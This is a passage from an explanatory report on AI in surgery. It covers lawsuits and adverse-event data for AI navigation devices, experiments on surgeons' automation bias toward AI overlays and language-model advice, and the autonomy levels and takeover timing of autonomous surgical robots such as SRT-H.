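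Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had an operation in Fort Worth in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a blood clot. She spent five days in intensive care, and doctors removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she still found it hard to walk without a brace. Dean also used TruDi in a similar operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. She alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the procedure, and she had a stroke the same day.

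In court, Ralph's lawyer cited Dean's records as evidence that the surgeon did not realise how close he was to the artery. Reuters could not examine the records, which are under a protective order. If the lawyer is right, the surgeon had full control of the instrument but no warning that he needed to stop. He could have overridden TruDi at any time, but to know that he should, he would have needed another way to check his position.

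Fernihough also alleges that Dean had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. Dean had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His attorney said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

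Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026.

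Reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four. But we can't tell how much more often the system failed without knowing the number of operations before and after the change. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation might hardly have changed. People may also have become more willing to report problems. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several may concern the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame.

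It is also unclear what the AI had to do with the alleged errors. According to Acclarent, the software used machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon had chosen. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system without AI can also get wrong if registration is poor. The new software might have disturbed the rest of the system, as Fernihough alleges, but poor registration could also explain the reported position errors.

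The wider figures have similar limits. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 of these reports, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The list covers much more than surgery, and a fault in an AI device may be in a cable or screen rather than the AI. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that only one was a real miss by the device. Other AI errors may be missing from the count because nobody noticed them.

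Recalls are somewhat better evidence of a defect, because someone has decided that a product needs correcting or withdrawing. Reuters reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale universities linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Although a recall of an AI device may have nothing to do with its AI, surgeons have reason to be especially careful with a new tool.

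### Does an overlay help surgeons notice an injury?

Ryu, Kamada and colleagues have since tested Eureka, the Japanese system that Kapil Sahnan used in London, in a randomised experiment with 150 surgeons (*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, 2026). The surgeons watched five clips from real keyhole bowel operations. Half the surgeons saw them with Eureka's colours and half without. Two clips showed an injury to a ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder, one showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed no injury.

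Each clip lasted two to three minutes, and the surgeons could watch it only once, at normal speed. They clicked when they thought an injury had occurred, then chose its type from a list. If they had not identified the moment, they could still report an injury at the end, but Ryu and colleagues separately counted those who recognised it during the 10 to 18 seconds in which it was happening.

| Clip | Correct with overlay | Correct without overlay | Recognised during the injury, with overlay | Recognised during the injury, without overlay |
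|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ureter injury, apparently routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| C: ureter injury, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| D: pancreas injury | 77.3% | 70.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| B: no injury, near the ureter | 88.0% | 90.7% | – | – |
| E: no injury, near the pancreas | 88.0% | 80.0% | – | – |

The overlay clearly helped surgeons recognise the ureter injuries, and false alarms did not increase significantly. The difference for the pancreas injury was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with the overlay, most surgeons failed to recognise the injury in clip A, and four out of five failed to do so while it was happening. The original surgical team had also missed it, and found it two days later. The surgeons watching the clips knew that some contained harmful events, so they were probably more suspicious than a surgeon would be during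 a routine operation.

This experiment tested whether AI helps surgeons notice surgical errors, not whether surgeons notice the AI's errors, but the two can overlap. In Clip A, after the injury, Eureka coloured part of the ureter but not the burnt segment further along, which began to leak urine. A surgeon who assumed that the colour marked the whole ureter could have mistaken the injured part for something else.

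Ryu and colleagues know of no published measurement of how accurately this version of Eureka outlines the ureter. A related model for hysterectomy had a Dice coefficient of about 0.51. This measures how well the software's outline matches an expert's:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (software's area + expert's area)

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. If the two outlines are the same size, a score of 0.51 means they share about half their area. Thin structures tend to score low because a small sideways error removes much of the overlap. A coloured line with a low score may therefore still lead the surgeon to the right place, but it is not a reliable guide to the exact edge of the ureter.

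The overlay's effect differed between surgeons with and without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery. On the pancreas injury, 81.3% of surgeons without the certificate were correct with the overlay and 63.3% without it. Among certified surgeons, 70.4% were correct with the overlay and 84.6% without it. The lower rate among certified surgeons was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21), but the difference in the overlay's effect between the two groups was (*p* = 0.035).

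Ryu and colleagues suggest that colours might distract experienced surgeons or interfere with how they usually search the picture, but they call this speculative. They ran the same test on all three injury clips without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one such result by luck. Experience also did not guarantee that a surgeon would notice an injury. Across both groups, 10 of 53 certified surgeons recognised the injury in clip A, compared with 37 of 97 uncertified ones.

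Because there were only three injuries, the results may depend heavily on those particular clips. One author works for Anaut, which makes Eureka, and Ryu has previously received research funding from the company. The employee took no part in the statistical analysis, and Anaut did not fund this study.

Software can also describe an operation in words instead of colouring the picture. An October 2026 study in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* found the safety checks in AI narration of gallbladder surgery unreliable. A statement that the critical view of safety is complete may be harder to check than a coloured overlay, because it need not show which structures the software has identified. The surgeon still has to confirm all three conditions of the critical view on the screen.

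### What to know before relying on a tool

A surgeon should first know what a tool is approved to do. Approval is weaker evidence of accuracy than patients might assume, because most AI-enabled devices in the United States do not require testing on patients. Manufacturers can instead cite earlier devices, including ones without AI, as Tuoi Tre News reports. The surgeon also needs to know which function is running. Ryu and colleagues used one Eureka model for the ureter and another for the pancreas, so an uncoloured ureter is not a sign of error if the pancreas model is running.

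The next question is which patients the developers tested it on. Cosma and colleagues found that much of the evidence on AI for gallbladder removal came from selected images or videos, often from a single hospital, and that difficult operations were underrepresented. A high average score on such a test may be little help in predicting how the AI will perform on a badly inflamed gallbladder. Data from five cadavers are also a poor basis for trusting the Johns Hopkins registration checker on a living patient's spine.

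Descriptions of known failures should be specific enough for the surgeon to act on. For an overlay, the surgeon needs to know how often it misses a structure and how often it colours the wrong one. For navigation, the surgeon needs to know the error at the target along each axis. A limit of 2 mm may be adequate in one place and dangerous in another. Cho and colleagues cite required accuracies between 0.0 and 3.8 mm for spine procedures.

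The surgeon also has to recognise when the input has become worse. Smoke, blood, a partly hidden structure, a different camera or heavy image compression can all impair software that reads video. For navigation, the warning signs include movement of the patient or tracker and changes in the tissue. These are reasons to recheck a landmark or take a new image before the next drill hole or cut.

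## Deciding whether to accept the AI's advice

A surgeon may have all the information needed to see that an AI suggestion is wrong and still follow it. This automation bias is more likely because the suggestion often appears before the surgeon has reached a view, checking it takes effort, and earlier suggestions were usually right.

### How a suggestion changes a judgement

One risk is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information one receives. If software tints a tube as the cystic duct before the surgeon has decided what it is, the surgeon asks whether there is any reason to doubt the label instead of asking which structure it is. When the gallbladder is badly inflamed, the surgeon may see no obvious reason to doubt the label even if the tube is actually the main bile duct.

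Psychologists measure the pull of advice by comparing a person's initial estimate (I), the advice (A) and the final estimate (F):

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Suppose a surgeon puts the risk of a complication at 10%, the software puts it at 30%, and the surgeon settles on 20%. The weight given to the software's advice is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the surgeon ignored the software and 1 if the surgeon adopted its figure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI moved 54% of the way. Moving halfway can be sensible if the advice is sound and independent of one's own estimate, but someone anchored by the advice also moves towards it when it is bad.

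Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI's figure influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier figure did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But at a rate of about 7%, experts who had been right on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

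Accepting a coloured label from the AI takes no effort, but to check it the surgeon has to stop, clean the lens and perhaps clear more tissue. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. The participants were not surgeons, and their task was far less serious than an operation.

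Checking also takes time that a surgeon may not have. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may have gone into useful thought or into checking the model's answers. A two-minute delay matters little when a surgeon is planning an operation, but it is a long time when a patient is bleeding.

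Finally, a run of correct outputs makes checking seem pointless, so the surgeon may understandably start to check less. Suppose that a proper check takes two minutes and catches any mistake. If the AI is wrong once in ten suggestions, the surgeon spends on average 20 minutes checking for each mistake found. If it is wrong once in 500, the surgeon spends almost 17 hours, and nearly every check confirms that the AI was right.

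*The digital scalpel*, a surgical commentary, compares this with autopilot use, where pilots became worse at detecting errors as they came to trust the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes a gradual shift from reasoning to passive confirmation, and notes that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. In the earlier algebra, *d* was the probability that the surgeon rejects a wrong suggestion. If surgeons scrutinize its suggestions less as the AI improves, *d* falls, and some of the benefit of the better AI is lost.

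### Following bad advice, missing what the AI missed, and rejecting good advice

Researchers call following wrong advice a commission error. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

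An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment published in *Radiology*. When the AI wrongly left a cancer unmarked, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these images less closely, pausing their gaze less often and for less time. The surgical equivalent is an overlay that leaves part of a ureter uncoloured, as Eureka did with the burnt segment in one of Ryu and colleagues' clips.

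The opposite failure is to reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions, and Barone and colleagues point out that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. Still, the physicians with access did not get most of the benefit the model could have offered.

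Surgeons can also make mistakes by ignoring AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten chest surgeons planned operations for 140 cases with and without AI that turned scans into three-dimensional models. With the AI, they made 41% fewer errors in identifying unusual anatomy and 35% fewer in choosing the procedure. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated system without a good reason may be acting as irresponsibly as one who follows it uncritically.

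Telling surgeons to be more sceptical is therefore not enough. A more sceptical surgeon rejects more wrong suggestions, but probably also more right ones. As shown algebraically, a review improves accuracy only if *d* exceeds *f*, the probability of rejecting a right suggestion. Barone and colleagues call the aim selective reliance, as opposed to habitual trust or rejection.

### Nineteen surgeons and the wrong overlays

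Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues measured both kinds of rejection in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. *The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES newsletter, 2026) summarizes the main results. Nineteen surgeons took part in the two-phase experiment, which used 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Overlays suggested where to cut. They were mock-ups rather than the output of a working AI, so the researchers could make some of them wrong on purpose.

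The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the AI's correct suggestions and 60.6% of its wrong ones (43 of 71). They could therefore tell good suggestions from bad to some extent, but the difference was only about 16 percentage points.

In the terms of the earlier formula, *d* was 0.394 and *f* was 0.231. The table applies these rates to 1,000 suggestions from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects |
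|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong suggestions | 61 | 39 |
| 900 right suggestions | 692 | 208 |

The surgeons' review brings only a modest benefit for a safeguard on which the whole arrangement is supposed to depend. About 8% of the suggestions they accept are still wrong, compared with 10% before the review. To achieve this, they reject 23% of the good suggestions, more than five for every bad one they catch.

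STITCHES also reports an overall accuracy of 65.4%. If this counts right suggestions accepted and wrong ones rejected, the published percentages fit 160 right suggestions, of which the surgeons accepted 123. In that case, the surgeons' judgement did not improve accuracy, since accepting all 231 suggestions without looking would have scored 69%. This does not make blind acceptance the better policy, because it would have let through all 71 wrong suggestions, and a wrong cut can do far more harm than a needless pause.

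STITCHES does not report the surgeons' unaided choices or define what counted as acceptance, so it is unclear how much of the 60.6% is automation bias. If most of those who accepted a wrong suggestion would have cut in the same place without the overlay, it failed to correct them but did not mislead them. If they had first chosen a safe place and then moved to the wrong one, the overlay caused the error. Both endanger the patient, but the first calls for giving surgeons better information about the anatomy, and the second for protecting them from the suggestion.

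The definition of acceptance also matters, because a surgeon who agrees that a line looks reasonable has not necessarily committed to cutting along it. Several places in the same picture may be safe to cut, so some surgeons who rejected a correct suggestion may simply have preferred another of them.

Still frames leave out much of what surgeons use to identify anatomy. During an operation, surgeons normally move the camera, pull the gallbladder to one side and watch how the tissue responds, and they can dissect further before committing themselves. They might have caught more of the wrong suggestions if they had been able to do this. On the other hand, they had no bleeding to manage and no operation to finish, and those pressures might have made them miss more.

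The mock overlays also make it hard to predict how surgeons would respond to a real system. The mistakes in them may have been easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes on blurred or inflamed tissue. If the reconstruction above is right, about 31% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than any hospital should tolerate. Surgeons who meet a mistake only once in several hundred suggestions have less reason to stay alert, so they might do worse than the 19 in the experiment.

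Seventy-one decisions is also a small sample. If the decisions were independent, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 49% and 71%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each surgeon probably made several of them. STITCHES concludes that developers should test guidance tools for automation bias before clinical use. That seems right even if the true rate is at the low end, because surgeons would still accept about half of the wrong suggestions.

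### Surgeons marking a language model's answers

Surgeons have more time to consider advice given before an operation, but it often comes as fluent text, which is harder to check than a line drawn on an image. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well senior heart surgeons could judge such text. Three surgeons wrote 15 difficult cases with reference answers, and five large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, answered the cases. Five other surgeons, who did not know which model had written which answer, marked each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as patient safety and whether the model had invented anything.

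After the first round, the surgeons saw the reference answers and could change their marks. They changed 7.57% of all marks from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. On the five criteria with the most weight, including safety, they changed 10.16% from yes to no and 3.68% from no to yes. In one case, they changed 27.2% of marks from yes to no. Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons mainly erred by accepting flawed reasoning that sounded clinically sensible.

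The pattern is plausible, but the study cannot show that each downward change corrected a mistake. The reference answers came from respected colleagues, so the surgeons may have anchored on those in turn. The five experienced surgeons also agreed little with one another. Leon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.08 in the first round and only 0.13 after everyone had read the same reference answers. With so little agreement about what a good answer is, it is hard to say which surgeons accepted too much.

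The surgeons were marking answers, not deciding how to treat a patient, and they did not have to write their own plan first. The models, which included GPT-4 and o1, are well behind those available in late 2026. The surgeons lowered their marks most often for the weakest model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B (9.46% of marks), and least often for the strongest, o1 (6.49%). Weaker models make more mistakes for surgeons to miss, so surgeons may well lower fewer marks for newer models, but they would not necessarily catch a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

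### How far experience protects

The best-known evidence on how experience affects the use of AI advice comes from radiology. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20%, 25% and 45%, respectively. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

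Sánchez, reviewing this experiment, treats findings from simulated reading as signals that need further study, not as proof of harm in practice. The radiologists had no real patients, and misleading suggestions may have been more frequent than in an ordinary clinic. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study, too, relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a surgeon's certainty about an assisted decision may come partly from the assistance.

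Automation bias can occur even when AI greatly improves accuracy overall. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 clinicians used knee scans to assess 200 cases of possible damage to the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Their mean accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors and affected clinicians at every level of expertise. About 1.6% of assessments were therefore wrong because a clinician had followed the AI, but withdrawing it to prevent those errors would have raised the total error rate from 3.6% to 12.8%.

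### Committing to a view before seeing the AI's

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from radiologists and other doctors making diagnoses. An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have the surgeon form an opinion before seeing the AI's. For example, the surgeon could say aloud which tube is the cystic duct before turning on an overlay. This takes a few seconds and lets the rest of the team know whether the surgeon and the software agree.

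Recording one's own judgment first does not seem to prevent anchoring, however. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study had recorded their own estimates two weeks earlier and still sometimes abandoned correct ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which some radiologists saw the AI's advice only after giving their own opinion. When the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The rate was apparently similar when the AI's advice came first, since the article says that an explanation roughly halved both rates, to about 17 or 18%.

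If a hospital keeps a written record of the surgeon's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final plan, it can also count how often the AI turned a good decision into a bad one and how often it did the reverse. Barone and colleagues propose a framework that compares the clinician's judgement with the AI's output and tracks harmful changes of mind as well as missed corrections. They say it still requires prospective validation. The framework is also much easier to apply to a plan than to a cut the surgeon makes a few seconds after looking at an overlay.

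### Explanations, uncertainty and silence

In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, the explanation was a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. The halving contrasts with the Johns Hopkins registration study, in which explanations did not make people more accurate, and with Vaccaro and colleagues, who found no significant average benefit. The heat maps may have helped because radiologists know what a suspicious area looks like and can see when the AI has relied on the wrong part of the image. Surgeons who know the anatomy might benefit in the same way, but a surgeon who has already misread the ducts may find a heat map over the wrong duct convincing.

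An AI can also show how uncertain it is, as the London pituitary display does, but the first operations with that display did not test whether the confidence figures improved decisions.

Another option is to withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee study estimated that this could reduce automation bias by 41.7%, which would prevent errors in about 0.7% of all assessments if the clinicians then got those cases right on their own. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw an AI's output with clinicians who were not shown uncertain outputs. Withholding reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed a problem that was there.

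Overlay software should not simply stop colouring a structure when it can't identify it reliably, because the surgeon could take the missing colour to mean that no duct or nerve is there. A visible notice that the software can't identify the area would at least let the surgeon distinguish uncertainty from a finding that the area is clear.

### Fewer prompts and no green light

Software that prompts the surgeon throughout an operation gives them more to check and more reason to stop paying attention. In the mammography experiment that AuntMinnie describes, readers spent 34 seconds on a case with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on a case with none. The prompts may not have caused all of the extra time, because the cases with more prompts may have been harder.

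Cosma and colleagues suggest that software could prompt a pause to confirm the critical view of safety, or warn when dissection comes close to a dangerous area. They also say that such systems need safeguards against automation bias and alarm fatigue, in which people hear so many warnings that they stop responding. A prompt to pause has an advantage over a label because it doesn't give the surgeon an answer to anchor on. But the software must detect the right moment, and a surgeon who comes to expect a prompt may forget to pause without one.

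An overlay's content matters as much as its timing. A label such as "cystic duct" is a claim about anatomy, while a line marked "cut here" or a green area marked "safe" also suggests a decision. Leivaditis and colleagues distinguish between AI that organises information and AI that shapes which options a clinician considers, and they warn that AI advice can strongly influence decisions even when it is formally only advice. The overlays in Morais and colleagues' experiment suggested a cut, so the acceptance rates may not apply to overlays that only name structures.

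Developers could avoid this by marking only the structures that the surgeon must not damage. But the surgeon may then treat every unmarked area as safe, which replaces a commission error with an omission error. The display would have to make clear which structures the software is designed to detect, and that it has not assessed unmarked tissue. The argument for this design rests on a proposed mechanism. A fairly simple test would be to compare how surgeons perform with the two kinds of overlay, with commission and omission errors planted in each.

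The surgeon should also be able to hide the overlay, both to see the tissue beneath it and to judge the anatomy again without the AI's suggestion. The London system has a foot pedal for this, and its overlay is off at the start. Starting with it off probably does more to prevent anchoring than hiding it later, because a surgeon who has seen a duct tinted as the cystic duct will remember the tint. But a surgeon who feels no doubt may not turn the overlay on, and would then miss any warning it could give.

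### Training on the AI's mistakes

General instruction about AI does not seem to protect physicians reliably against its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, they worked through six diagnostic cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group that received suggestions without errors and 73.3% in the group whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

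AI-Rx attributes the difference in accuracy to exposure to AI, but both groups in the trial received AI advice. The trial shows that wrong advice made physicians less accurate than right advice did, even though they had learned about the technology and were free to reject its suggestions. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the training helped.

Surgeons could practice on examples that deliberately include AI errors, which would be more specific than a course on how AI works. They could watch video from difficult operations, decide whether to accept each overlay, and then learn whether the overlay was right. This practice could give them accurate expectations of how the system performs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a possible way to reduce automation bias. The errors should be real ones from the tool the surgeons will use, as in any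 test of how well surgeons check the AI's advice.

The exercises would also need correct overlays in roughly the proportion surgeons will meet in practice. If half the examples are wrong, surgeons may learn to reject whatever the software shows, which would raise their score for catching errors without improving their judgement. A hospital should therefore measure both *d* and *f* before and after the training, and again some months later, once the surgeons are used to an AI that is nearly always right.

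## Taking over from a robot that acts on its own

A surgeon who doubts an overlay can cut somewhere else, but if a robot is moving the instrument by itself, the cut goes ahead unless the surgeon stops it. The surgeon therefore has to act in time as well as judge correctly. This is the problem of takeover, in which the surgeon resumes direct control from the robot.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers grade surgical robots by how much they do without the surgeon's direct control. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, an international technical report divides the work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) defined six levels by how the surgeon and the robot share these functions, and used them to sort the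 49 surgical robots they found in FDA records from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | FDA-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | There is no robot | Everything | Not counted |
| 1: robot assistance | Copies, steadies or constrains the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement directly and continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Selects the action and supplies the information it needs | 4 (8%) |
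| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Selects or revises a plan, then supervises | 3 (6%) |
| 4: high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out after approval and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan, supervises, and intervenes on request or by choice | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Plans and completes the whole operation without needing approval or help | May watch and intervene | 0 |

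With a Level 1 robot, such as the widely used da Vinci, the surgeon never gives up control, so there is nothing to take over. Takeover becomes an issue at Level 2. The AquaBeam, for example, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. At Level 3, TSolution One mills bone for a knee or hip implant while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Robots already remove tissue by themselves in some patients, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has reviewed.

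The count ends in December 2023, so it leaves out newer robots. As Lee and colleagues point out, the levels also indicate little about danger, which depends on the procedure. One of their three Level 3 robots harvests hair follicles, while a surgeon using a Level 1 robot can cut the main bile duct.

Experts also sometimes assign different levels to the same machine. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, but the surgeon validates the plan first, which fits Level 3 on Lee and colleagues' scale. Supervised autonomy, in which a robot carries out a step by itself under a surgeon who can intervene, covers Levels 2 to 4 on their scale, but some scales use the term only for Level 3. A hospital considering such a robot would learn more from asking how far it can move, and what it can cut, before the surgeon can stop it than from asking its level.

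### A robot that clips and cuts by itself

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that went well beyond preprogrammed movements. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer used a da Vinci robot to carry out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal. A team led from Johns Hopkins University tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and it completed the steps on all eight without human intervention.

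SRT-H consists of two AI models. The first, a planner, uses the endoscope image to produce an instruction in plain words, such as "grab gallbladder". The second turns the instruction and the camera images into movements of the robot's arms. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the planner produces a new instruction every three seconds, and the second model generates about two seconds of movement at a time. The team trained both models on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders.

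According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the researchers made some of these recordings by deliberately putting the robot in a bad position, such as with the grippers misaligned, and then demonstrating how to recover. The planner therefore produces an instruction for the next task, an instruction for a correction, and a flag that determines which one the robot follows. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and a correction redirects it to one. In others, the clip applier overshoots the target or the grasper misses the gallbladder. ZME Science reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure.

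The planner predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot still finished, perhaps because the planner can follow a poor correction with a better one three seconds later. A later correction can make up for a missed grasp, but it would not undo a cut through the wrong duct.

People can also correct the robot by speaking to it. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left". The robot still controls the movement after a spoken correction, so the surgeon does not have to take over completely. But the sentence takes about two seconds to say, and an instrument moving at 5 mm per second would travel 10 mm in that time. Speech is therefore better suited to guiding a robot working slowly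 than to preventing an injury.

The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders, which is encouraging, but a robot that failed in 31% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The procedure had 17 steps, and if each succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 17 in only about 84% of cases.

The test also left out much of what makes the operation difficult. Tissue outside the body does not bleed or move with breathing, although the team used red dye to imitate blood. The visual illusion behind most bile duct injuries arises during the dissection, before the clipping and cutting that the robot performed. SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a comparison where the instruments made the movements without clipping or cutting anything, though a slower robot may be an advantage for a supervisor.

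### Tests on living animals

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an earlier robot from some of the same researchers, operated on a living animal in 2022, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. STAR relied on a special endoscope and on markers placed on the tissue, whereas SRT-H uses ordinary camera images.

In August 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that a robot had performed several tasks by itself in a living animal, using only the endoscope picture. The robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels, which CUHK (2025) presents as jobs for a surgeon's "third hand". *MACAW* (2026), a paper on robotic removal of damaged tissue, identifies the animals as pigs. The announcement does not include success rates or how often a surgeon had to step in. Researchers have since used an autonomous camera assistant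 throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a lower workload with it than with human assistance, but a surgeon can correct a badly aimed camera much more easily than a badly placed clip.

There is no evidence from patients for robots of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest cancer surgery, reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI. Bone-milling robots are already in use, but they do not decide what to do next from a camera image.

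A surgeon controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from two living pigs, so the robots were less independent than they looked. *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported the operations in July, after *Nature* had published the results. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a senior surgeon sitting at a console and moving hand controls while the humanoid copied the movements. People clipped the duct and artery by hand because the team had no clip applier that fitted the robot. The surgeon spent about 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second, which involved a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver.

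These operations are therefore Level 1 and involve no takeover, even though the robot is humanoid. SRT-H, which looks like any other da Vinci robot, chose its own movements and did the clipping that the humanoid could not do.

### What happens during a takeover

To take over, the surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand the state of the operation, decide whether to intervene, and regain control of the instruments. The robot may keep moving throughout. Suppose that an instrument is moving at 5 mm per second and that the takeover lasts 1.5 seconds. The instrument travels 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 mm, roughly the width of the main bile duct. The times in this table are illustrative too:

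| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 s | 2.5 mm |
| Understanding | 0.4 s | 2.0 mm |
| Deciding | 0.3 s | 1.5 mm |
| Regaining control | 0.3 s | 1.5 mm |
| Total | 1.5 s | 7.5 mm |

Takeover time is counted from the moment the robot goes wrong, which may be well before anyone could tell. A clip applier moving toward both tubes looks at first like one moving toward the correct tube. If the surgeon has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, a robot that clips the main duct appears to be working correctly, so the surgeon never takes over.

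To understand the state of the operation, the surgeon needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to come next. A surgeon who watched a robot place the first two clips, instead of placing them, may have to look again to see where they are, and may not know whether the next movement is a third clip or a cut. SRT-H's planner outputs each task in words, so a screen could show the step the robot is attempting. The surgeon would still have to check the tissue to find out what the robot has done.

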